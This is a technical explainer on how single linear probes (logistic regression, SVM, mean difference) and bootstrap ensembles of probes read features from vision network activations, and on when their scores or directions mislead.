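# Single linear probes and bootstrap ensembles of probes on vision networks: how they work and when they mislead

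## What a probe is and what its success can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of part of a neural network to test whether that activity reveals some property of the input. For a vision network, the input is an image, and a feature here means any property of the image that people can label, such as "has stripes" or "is on grass". If a probe predicts a feature well on images it was not trained on, the feature is decodable from that part of the network. Training a probe takes little compute because the network itself does not change. Researchers use probes to compare layers, to check networks for sensitive information and to find candidates for closer study.

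### Layers, activations and pooling

A vision network computes its answer in stages called layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers a layer produces for one image are the activation at that layer, and a probe treats them as a single vector. The vector's length and what its entries stand for depend on the network's design.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) arranges its numbers in a grid. Each position has one number per channel, and each channel holds the responses of one learned filter as it slides across the image. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels partway through, then 14 by 14 with 1,024 channels, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048. These grids have 401,408, 200,704 and 100,352 entries. Using every entry would give a small classifier a lot of weights, so researchers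 usually apply average pooling first, which keeps only each channel's mean over all positions. This shrinks the three vectors to 512, 1,024 and 2,048 entries, so the deepest layer's vector becomes the longest instead of the shortest.

Average pooling discards where in the image a channel responded, and each position in the 7 by 7 grid contributes only a forty-ninth of its value to the mean. A feature that occupies a small part of the picture, such as the colour of a beak, may therefore be faint after pooling even if it is clear in the grid.

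*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other common design, the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel square image in 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network adds one more token, called the class token or CLS token, that doesn't correspond to any patch. Attention, which mixes information between tokens, lets the CLS token collect the information used for the final classification. Every token has the same length at every layer, which is 768 numbers in the smallest of the three original models and 1,024 and 1,280 in the larger two.

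A probe on a vision transformer can take the CLS token, the mean of the patch tokens, or both concatenated, which doubles the vector's length. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) uses the concatenated vector. Some recent networks, such as SigLIP 2, have no CLS token and pool with attention instead. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) uses attention pooling in the probe. The probe then has pooling weights to fit as well, and the readout as a whole is no longer linear.

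The choice of tokens affects a probe's score. In a version of CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that probes on the CLS token did worse than probes on averaged patch tokens in the middle layers and better in the last ones. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that probes on single patch tokens classified whole images poorly in the upper layers of a standard vision transformer, probably because each token still described mainly its own part of the picture. When the same team trained a transformer with average pooling instead of the CLS token, one token from the top layers did about as well as all of them pooled. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of token more than the layer. Current practice is to match the token to the label. For example,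 *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the CLS token to classify whole images and the patch tokens to label regions.

### The procedure

Probing takes five steps.

1. Choose a layer, and a way of pooling it.
2. Collect images and label each one for the feature. Images that have it are positives, the others negatives.
3. Run the images through the network and record the activation at the chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
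4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
5. Score the classifier on images that played no part in the fitting.

A probe can be trained on a few hundred images. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, probed a bird classifier for 112 visual attributes, using 200 positive and 200 negative images for each attribute and another 100 images for scoring.

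The last step is essential because perfect training accuracy means very little. With 400 labelled images and a pooled activation of 2,048 numbers, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training positives from the training negatives without error, even if the labels are random.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, defines the setup formally. The network f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is the activation at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to the feature. The probe's accuracy depends on f, g and the datasets used to train each of them, so it is not a fact about the network alone.

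### The first probes on vision networks

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to vision and named it. Belinkov traces the same idea in language research to two 2015 papers that fitted classifiers to word vectors. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. Their probes predicted the network's own target classes rather than separate features such as stripes. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, these classes are 1,000 kinds of object.

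In ResNet-50 they averaged each channel over positions and fitted a probe after each of 16 blocks of layers. The probes' error on validation images was 0.99 on the raw input, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. It fell at every step but one, where it rose from 0.76 to 0.77 as the grid shrank to 14 by 14. In Inception v3, another CNN, each early layer outputs a few million numbers, and a single probe on all of them would have taken several gigabytes of storage, so they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen entries of the activation. The classes again became steadily easier to separate with depth.

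Neither comparison between layers is entirely fair. As Alain and Bengio acknowledge, a thousand entries is a quarter of one Inception layer and a tiny fraction of another. Pooled ResNet vectors grow longer with depth, which could by itself help the later probes. That effect appears small, since Raghu and colleagues saw only a very minor improvement when they lengthened the early ResNet vectors to roughly match the late ones.

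Probes improve with depth even though a later layer, which is computed entirely from the earlier one, cannot contain more information about the image. This limit is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. Alain and Bengio explain the improvement by saying that a linear probe measures how convenient the information is to use, and that a network's work is largely to make it more convenient. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the same image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

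### Three claims behind one score

People have taken a high probe score as evidence for three different claims: that the labels can be predicted from the activations, that the probe responds to the named feature, and that the network uses that feature. A dataset of birds shows how these claims differ.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Suppose someone trains a network on these images, then fits a probe for "shows a waterbird" to one of its layers, and the probe is right on 95% of new images mixed in the same proportions.

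That result shows that, for images of this kind, one can predict the label from the activations. But training didn't necessarily put the information there. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

The score doesn't show whether the probe responds to the bird, because a probe that responded only to water would also score 95%. Water is a correlate of the feature, a different property that tends to occur with it. In the dataset's test images, each kind of bird appears equally often against both backgrounds, so a probe for water would fall to 50%, the level of guessing, while a probe for birds would remain accurate.

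The claim about use concerns the network's behaviour, and a probe can satisfy the other two claims without establishing this one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) removed the last layer of a network trained on Waterbirds and fitted a new one by logistic regression, using images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. The new layer is in effect a probe on the final activations. Accuracy on each network's worst combination was 74.9% with the original layer and 92.9% with the new one. Background cannot explain the second figure, so the kind of bird was already decodable from the activations, and the original output layer had given it too little weight.

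In a harsher version of the experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. The network scored 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, which is below guessing. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. Information about the bird therefore did reach the output, but the background outweighed it when the two conflicted. How much a network uses a feature can depend on the image.

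To show that a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers need to alter the activation while the network is running and record what happens to the output. Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed that the network used this information. The current consensus is stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists "the network uses this" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support, and recommends probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

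### Why researchers prefer simple probes

Most probes are linear, meaning they score an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. They are appealing partly because fitting one by logistic regression is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) gives another reason, which is that if a linear probe can decode a feature, later layers could in principle decode it easily too.

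The main argument for linear probes is that a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), can combine the numbers in an activation into something the original network never computed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that if a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may come from the probe's own power. Some evidence comes from language research, where Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, trained probes on random labels as a control. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones. The gap was smaller for nonlinear probes, which suggests that they could succeed by memorising.

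*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) provides an example from chemistry. The experiment removed from a network's activations everything that linearly predicted a material's composition, then tested whether the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, could still be recovered. Linear regression explained none of the variation in mass, while boosted decision trees, a much more flexible method, explained 68% to 95% of it. Nonlinear traces of the composition had survived the removal, but the trees had to combine them to predict the mass, so their score reflects that computation as much as it reflects the activations.

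Because a linear probe is so simple, it can miss a feature that is present in the activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The activations for the four animals sit at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras and lions opposite cows. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can tell the animals apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The probe's weighted sums for tigers and zebras always add up to the same total as those for lions and cows, so the first two cannot both be positive while the other two are both negative. A linear probe for stripes would therefore fail, even though the striped animals occupy two distinct clusters.

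Results differ on how much linear probes miss in practice. On the bird classifier, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that an SVM with a curved boundary substantially outperformed linear probes, especially in the deeper layers. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), which tests whether image classifiers have lost information that someone tried to delete, suggests a smaller gap. An MLP probe raised the recovery score from 83.3% to 86.7% in one case and lowered it from 88.1% to 87.1% in another. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) examined when activations are additive, meaning that the activation for "striped cat" is the sum of a vector for "striped" and a vector for "cat". Additivity would rule out the square, because stripes would shift every animal in the same direction. Their tests suggest that activations in large pretrained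 networks are only partly additive.

Some researchers reject the preference for simple probes. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that anyone who wants the best estimate of how much information an activation contains should use the most complex probe available. They are right about that question, but a complex probe is a poor guide to what the network has made easy to read, which is what most people who fit probes want to know. Either way, a low score from a linear probe does not show that the feature is absent.

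### Three kinds of linear probe

Linear probes differ in how their weights are fitted. A logistic-regression probe turns the weighted sum into a probability and uses the weights that best fit the training labels, usually with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting noise. A support vector machine (SVM) probe uses the boundary with the widest margin between positives and negatives. *FastCAV* (2025) describes the role of SVM probes in vision research, where the direction perpendicular to the boundary is called a concept activation vector (CAV). A bootstrap ensemble averages the outputs of many logistic-regression probes, each fitted to a random resample of the labelled images drawn with replacement.

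The first two are standard tools. There seems to be no published study comparing the third with single probes on a vision network, so arguments for or against it have to rely on theory and on experiments with related methods.

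## The direction that logistic regression, SVMs and mean differences each find

A linear probe scores an activation a as s = w·a + b, where w is the weight vector and b is a constant. The direction of w determines how the probe ranks images, because changing the length of w or the value of b does not change the ranking. Logistic regression, SVMs and mean differences can find different directions from the same labelled activations.

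The label y is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. An image's signed score, y times s, is above zero when the image falls on the correct side of the probe's boundary.

### Three ways to choose the weights

A logistic-regression probe turns the score into a probability that the image has the feature, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). To fit one to n labelled images, a program looks for the w and b that minimise

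(1/n) ∑ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the logistic loss averaged over the images. An image's loss is close to zero when it is far on the correct side of the decision boundary, and grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the boundary when it is far on the wrong side. The second term is the L2 penalty, the squared length of w times a strength λ that the researcher chooses.

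A linear SVM replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), which is exactly zero once the signed score reaches 1. The quantity to minimise is

½‖w‖² + C ∑ max(0, 1 − yᵢsᵢ)

The constant C works in the opposite direction from λ, so a small C means strong regularisation. Carmichael and Marron (2017) describe the geometry in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*. The activations with scores of exactly +1 and −1 form two flat surfaces parallel to the boundary, each 1/‖w‖ away from it. This distance is the margin, so a shorter w means a wider margin. If some linear boundary puts every training image on its correct side, the data are separable, and a hard-margin SVM can find the shortest w that gives every image a signed score of at least 1.

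The mean-difference probe needs no search and has no penalty to set:

w = (mean activation of the positives) − (mean activation of the negatives)

*FastCAV* subtracts the mean of all the images, instead of the mean of the negatives, from the mean of the positives. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas, which produce the same direction because the overall mean lies on the line between the two class means. The FastCAV vector is therefore the mean difference multiplied by the fraction of images that are negatives.

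### Which images shape each direction

All three weight vectors are, up to length, a weighted average of the positives minus a weighted average of the negatives. They differ in how much each image counts. For logistic regression, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

λw = (1/n) ∑ yᵢqᵢaᵢ, with qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢsᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for image i, so the images it gets wrong or nearly gets wrong count most. Images it classifies correctly with high confidence count very little, but their weight is never zero.

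The SVM gives an image a weight of zero if its signed score is above 1 and a weight of C if the score is below 1. An image with a score of exactly 1, on the edge of the margin, can have any weight from zero to C. The images with non-zero weights are the support vectors. The mean difference weights every image in a class equally.

| Signed score of the image | Weight in logistic regression | Weight in an SVM (as a multiple of C) | Weight in the mean difference |
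|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone adds fifty images of obvious zebras to the positives for "has stripes". The mean difference moves towards the average zebra image. An SVM that already scores them all above 1 doesn't change, and logistic regression barely changes. But a hard-margin SVM puts no upper limit on the weight of any one image, so a single mislabelled image near the boundary can change its direction a lot.

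With high-dimensional activations, an SVM's support vectors can include most of the training images, not just a handful of borderline ones. *FastCAV* reports SVMs that separated 50 images of a concept from 50 random images, using unpooled activations from seven networks. Between 52% and 88% of the concept images were support vectors, as were 79% to nearly 100% of the random ones. Carmichael and Marron's geometry helps explain this. When activations have at least about as many dimensions as there are images, some directions give all the positives one identical score and all the negatives another. An SVM can then place most of the images on the edge of its margin.

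The SVM direction is fairly close to the mean difference, as expected when most images contribute to it. *FastCAV* reports an average cosine similarity between the two of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. This is an angle of roughly 26 to 36 degrees, which is small for vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries, since two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

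### Why logistic regression and SVMs usually agree

A probe's training images are usually separable. Without a penalty, logistic regression then has no best weight vector. Once every image is on its correct side, doubling w and b doubles every signed score and lowers the loss, so w can grow forever. Its direction settles down all the same. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent it converges to the direction of the hard-margin SVM. After t steps,

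w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the SVM solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets.

This happens because the weights qᵢ are very nearly e^(−yᵢsᵢ) for large signed scores. If two images have signed scores of 5 and 10, the first counts about 150 times as much as the second. If w then doubles in length, the scores become 10 and 20, and the first image counts about 22,000 times as much. As w grows, only the images closest to the boundary still contribute to the updates, and w ends up as a combination of those images alone, which is the condition that defines the SVM solution.

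Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the two directions only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Almost nobody trains a probe for that long. The theorem also assumes a probe without the constant b. Appending a 1 to every activation includes b, but as Soudry and colleagues point out, the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b² and can differ slightly from the standard SVM.

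A related result matters more for everyday probing, because many standard programs fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty and run until the loss stops improving. Rosset and others, cited by Soudry and colleagues, showed in 2004 that L2-regularised logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty strength λ shrinks to zero. With a weak penalty and separable data, such a probe should therefore be close to an SVM, whichever optimiser the program uses.

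### When they differ

Strong regularisation pulls both probes away from the maximum-margin direction and towards the mean difference. In logistic regression, a large λ makes w so short that all the images have nearly the same score. Every positive then has the same weight, as does every negative, so the weighted averages become plain averages. Carmichael and Marron prove that an SVM trained on m positive and m negative images finds exactly the mean difference direction when C is below 2/(mD²), where D is the largest distance between a positive and a negative. With balanced classes, logistic regression and SVMs therefore agree at both extremes of regularisation but can differ in between.

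When the classes are unbalanced, strongly regularized logistic regression still tends to the plain mean difference, but an SVM may not. The total weight on each side of an SVM must be equal and no image can count for more than C, so with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, the negatives cannot all count fully. Carmichael and Marron call the result a cropped mean difference, because negatives outside the margin drop out of the average. They also show that when C is below half the threshold (with m now the size of the larger class), an unbalanced SVM assigns every training image to the larger class. The constant b causes this failure, and the direction may still rank the images well, so someone who looks only at accuracy could discard a useful probe.

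Logistic regression and SVMs can also find different directions when the classes overlap. If no linear boundary separates the training images, logistic regression has a finite best w even without a penalty, and every image influences it. Images beyond the margin on the correct side still have no influence on an SVM. The size of the difference depends on how the activations in each class are distributed. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the two losses favour the same direction given enough data. If one class has an unusual subgroup far on the correct side, that subgroup will slightly change the logistic-regression direction but won't affect the SVM.

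The optimiser can also affect the direction a probe finds. Many researchers train probes with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that when Adam uses the whole dataset at each step, unregularised logistic regression converges to a different maximum-margin solution. An SVM maximises the smallest signed score divided by the Euclidean length of w, whereas Adam replaces that length with the largest absolute entry of w. This favours vectors whose entries are all about the same size, because enlarging the smaller entries doesn't increase the divisor. With one positive example at (3, 1), one negative at (−3, −1) and no constant, the SVM direction is (3, 1) and the Adam direction is (1, 1), 27 degrees away.

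That result leaves out a small constant, ε, which practical versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that with a small ε the probe first approaches the Adam solution and turns towards the SVM direction only much later. The number of steps this takes grows as a power of 1/ε, or exponentially if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With the usual default, 1/ε is 100 million, so an ordinary training run probably stops long before the turn. Batch size also matters, as *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the SVM direction when it updates on one example at a time.

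An L2 penalty removes most of this uncertainty because the regularised loss has a single best w, which any optimiser that reaches the minimum will find. Without the penalty, two people who both report "a logistic-regression probe" may have measured different directions.

### Why the best classifier need not point along the feature

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Stripes in an image raise the first by 2 on average and don't affect the second. Both numbers vary for reasons unrelated to stripes, such as the brightness of the photograph. Brightness raises both, so they tend to rise and fall together. Within each class, each number has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The difference between the class means is d = (2, 0), so the stripe feature lies along the first axis of activation space.

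The mean-difference probe uses the first number alone. The two classes are then 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. A better probe also uses the second number, which contains no information about stripes but a good deal about brightness. If the probe subtracts k times the second number from the first, the classes stay 2 apart, while the variance within each class becomes

1 − 1.6k + k²

The variance is smallest at k = 0.8, where it is 0.36 (a standard deviation of 0.6). The best probe therefore points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the feature's own axis.

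AUROC measures how much this helps. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. If the classes are Gaussian, the difference between two such scores is also Gaussian. Its mean is the gap between the class means, and its variance is twice the within-class variance. AUROC is then Φ(gap / (√2 × within-class standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

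| Probe | Direction | Gap between classes | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Best linear probe | (1, −0.8) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The general formula for the best direction, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, is V⁻¹d, where V is the covariance matrix within each class. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, logistic regression approaches the same direction as the number of images grows. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this in two dimensions. For a fixed first weight, the variance of the scores is smallest when the second weight is minus the covariance divided by the variance of the second number, here −0.8/1. As this variance of the scores falls, the expected logistic loss improves, and so does the expected SVM margin if there is enough separable data.

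*FastCAV* gives the condition under which the two directions agree. If the activations within each class vary equally in all directions, V is a multiple of the identity matrix, and V⁻¹d points the same way as d. There is no reason to expect activations in real networks to meet this condition. But the best probe's advantage depends on knowing the correlations between activations, which a probe has to estimate from labelled images. With few images, the estimate can be poor enough that the mean difference predicts better.

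### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and tried to interpret the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the data. In the stripes example, (1, −0.8) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies the same distinction to vision networks, calling the filter a decoding direction and the pattern an encoding direction.

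A filter can give a large weight to a number that doesn't carry the feature. In the example, the second weight is 80% as large as the first, but it only cancels brightness. If the covariance were −0.8 instead, the best filter would be (1, 0.8), even though stripes would affect the activation in the same way. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that the unrelated variation, which they call the distractor, largely determines the direction of the weights.

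Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the pattern. If V is the covariance matrix within each class, then V(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which lies along the first axis again. Neuroscientists still use this conversion routinely, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

Pahde and colleagues applied the idea to concept activation vectors. Their Pattern-CAV comes from a regression that predicts each number in the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. For a feature that is either present or absent, this regression gives the mean difference, so Pattern-CAV, FastCAV and the mean-difference probe all find the same direction.

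To test it, they needed images for which the true direction was known. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. Each image with the feature had a twin without it, and the difference between the twins' activations gave the true direction for that image. The mean difference was closer to the true direction than the SVM's direction was in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a CNN, and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating images with the feature from images without it, which is the same trade-off as in the two-number example.

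The direction also depends on the scale of each number in the activations. Multiplying one of these numbers by 1,000 in every activation makes the corresponding entry in the mean difference 1,000 times larger, but it makes the weight in an unregularised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller, because a smaller weight now produces the same score. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before fitting brought SVM directions closer to the true one, though the mean difference was still closer.

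The mean difference is limited too, because it includes everything that differs on average between the positives and the negatives. The example assumed that brightness was unrelated to stripes. If the striped animals had also been photographed in brighter light, the second number would have differed between the classes and the mean difference would have tilted towards brightness.

### Consequences for experiments that use the direction

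Many experiments use a probe direction to change an activation or to measure the network's sensitivity to a feature. A filter can mislead in both cases, as the stripes example shows.

Suppose a researcher wants to add stripes to the average negative. Adding (2, 0) moves its activation to the average positive. Adding the same amount of stripes along the filter means adding (2, −1.6), which puts the activation farther from the centre of the positives, relative to their spread, than about 97% of real positives are. If the network then behaves oddly, the cause may be the unusual activation rather than the stripes.

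The researcher may also want to remove stripes by deleting the part of each activation along the probe direction. If they delete the filter direction, a new probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.75 on what remains. Deleting the mean difference instead gives the two classes identical means, so the best linear probe scores 0.5, no better than guessing. In a real network, a nonlinear probe may still succeed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting a feature's direction in a vision network can leave information in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic probe can recover it.

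Sensitivity tests measure how the output would change if the activation moved slightly along the probe direction. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, TCAV, which reports the fraction of a class's images for which the output would rise. If a network's output is simply the second number, stripes make no difference to it. Moving along the mean difference correctly leaves this output unchanged, but moving along the filter lowers it for every image, so TCAV would wrongly report that stripes count against the class. Pahde and colleagues found this kind of error in a simulation, where the classifier ignored a feature but the test result for that feature, using the SVM's direction, depended on the direction of the unrelated noise.

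They also tried to stop networks from relying on the timestamps by retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity along the probe direction. In VGG16, an attribution method traced 62% of the network's decision to the timestamp before the correction. That share fell to 26% with the mean difference, but only to 55% with an SVM and 54% with logistic regression. In ResNet-18, another CNN, the share started at 30% and was still 28% to 29% after correction with any of the directions. When ResNet-18 had to classify artificially brightened X-rays, its accuracy was 74% after the correction based on logistic regression and 67% after the one based on the mean difference.

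Logistic regression or an SVM is a good default for detecting a feature, and the mean difference is a better default for altering one. An experiment that does both can use a different vector for each.

### Kernel SVMs

A kernel SVM can draw a curved boundary. It computes the score from the similarity between the new activation and each support vector:

s = ∑ αᵢyᵢk(aᵢ, a) + b

The αᵢ are the weights of the training images, and the kernel k is a similarity function that the researcher chooses. If k is the ordinary dot product, this is the linear SVM again. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, e^(−γ‖aᵢ − a‖²), which makes each support vector mainly affect the scores of nearby activations. As Carmichael and Marron note, a kernel SVM is still a linear classifier, but in a transformed version of the activation space.

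The transformation can let an SVM separate classes that a linear probe cannot. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The product of the two coordinates is +1 for the striped animals (tigers and zebras) and −1 for the plain ones (lions and cows). The kernel k(a, a′) = (a·a′)² gives the SVM access to that product, so it can separate the two groups.

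However, as with other flexible probes, the kernel computed the product, and the network may never have done so. A probe with a flexible enough kernel might recognise stripes from the raw pixels, so a positive result means little unless it is compared with the score of a probe that uses the same kernel on the pixels or on an earlier layer.

A kernel SVM has no single probe direction in the original activation space. The direction in which its score rises fastest usually changes from one activation to the next, so there is no fixed vector to add or remove. It is most useful after a linear probe has failed, for testing whether the information is missing or present but not linearly separable.

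## How a bootstrap ensemble is built and what averaging changes

Leo Breiman introduced the general method behind bootstrap ensembles in 1996 and called it bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". Averaging many probes trained this way may give a better classifier than a single probe, and the disagreement among them may indicate how much to trust the result.

### The algorithm

Take n labelled images and their activations at one layer.

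1. Draw n images at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some images come up several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a logistic-regression probe to this resample. An image that came up twice counts twice.
3. Repeat both steps B times to obtain B members.
4. To score a new image, apply every member to its activation and average the outputs.

A resample of n images leaves out a given image with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. A resample of 400 images therefore contains about 253 distinct ones, or 63%. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) treats a resample as random whole-number weights on the images. For large n, an image has weight p with probability 1/(e·p!), so about 37% of images have weight 0, 37% have weight 1, 18% have weight 2 and 8% have a higher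 weight. A program that accepts weights can fit each member without copying any activations.

Bootstrapping adds little computation because the network has to process each image only once. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) used 100 resamples to test how reliably a method names single neurons. On ConvNeXt, a CNN, the resampling added only about 30% to the running time.

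If positives are rare, their number can vary a lot between resamples. With 20 positives among 400 images, a resample usually contains 11 to 29 of them. Drawing the positives and negatives separately keeps both classes at their original size.

Because each member leaves out about 37% of the images, one can score every labelled image using only the members that did not train on it. This "out-of-bag" score estimates performance without a separate validation set. It is no longer a fair final test once someone has used it to choose the penalty or the layer.

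The procedure assumes that the images are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of each of 40 animals. If a program draws individual photographs, a given animal will be missing from only about one resample in 25,000. Nearly every member then trains on every animal, and the members agree more than probes trained on different animals would. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) lists dependence between observations among the known reasons the bootstrap fails. The usual remedy is to draw 40 animals with replacement and include all ten photographs of each animal drawn. The same applies to frames from one video, pictures of one scene and scans of one patient. The split between training and test images should also be by group, or the test set will contain near copies of the training images.

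### Averaging logits, probabilities or votes

A member's weighted sum, before the conversion to a probability, is its logit. If member k has weights wₖ and constant bₖ, the average logit for an activation a is

(1/B) ∑ (wₖ·a + bₖ) = w̄·a + b̄

where w̄ is the mean weight vector and b̄ the mean constant. The ensemble is therefore a single linear probe. Once it is complete, the researcher can delete the members and keep w̄, which has a direction like any other probe and can serve in the same experiments.

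Members with longer weight vectors have more influence on this average. The lengths can differ a lot if the penalty is weak and the data are separable, because the length then depends on how narrow the gap between the classes is in each resample. Scaling every weight vector to length one before averaging gives the members equal influence.

Averaging probabilities, or counting how many members classify the image as positive, generally does not produce a linear probe. It can also change which of two images ranks higher:

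| | Logits of three members | Mean logit | Mean probability | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image X | 6, −1, −1 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 1/3 |
| Image Y | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 3/3 |

X ranks above Y by mean logit because one very confident member outweighs the other two. That member has less influence on the mean probability, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so Y ranks first. Voting discards each member's confidence, and with B members it allows only B + 1 different scores, so many inputs tie. When probabilities or votes are averaged, the ensemble no longer has a single direction that a researcher could add to an activation or remove from it.

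Whether the ensemble averages logits or probabilities probably matters little for ranking when the members broadly agree. Some evidence comes from *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses probes on language models to predict whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it. The method averages logits over resamples and then over layers. Averaging probabilities over layers instead raised AUROC by at most 0.0018 in 18 combinations of model and dataset.

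### The objection that one probe should do as well

Averaging the logits of linear probes gives another linear probe. This may seem pointless, because logistic regression already searches all linear probes for the best one and would have found the average if it were better.

This is correct about the training images. The penalised loss has a single minimum, and the probe fitted to the full dataset sits there, so any other weight vector, including w̄, has a higher loss on that dataset. The shape of the loss also guarantees something in the ensemble's favour. Because the logistic loss is convex, the loss of the average is never greater than the average loss of the members:

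L(w̄) ≤ (1/B) ∑ L(wₖ)

The inequality holds on any set of images, including new ones. But it compares the ensemble only with its own members, each trained on fewer distinct images than the full-data probe. It also doesn't apply to AUROC, which is not a convex loss.

The objection fails on new images because the optimiser minimises loss only on the labelled images. With 400 images and 2,048 numbers per activation, some of what it fits is chance patterns in those images. A different linear probe can have a higher training loss and still predict better on new images, as the mean difference sometimes does when labelled images are scarce.

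Guo and colleagues provide a direct test of this argument, though they averaged over layers instead of resamples. They combined one probe score per layer in two ways, with equal weights and with weights fitted by Fisher's linear discriminant. Fisher's method can choose equal weights, so by its own criterion it never does worse than the plain average on the training data. With all the training data, the two methods differed by at most 0.72 AUROC points on held-out examples, and the fitted weights were slightly worse on average.

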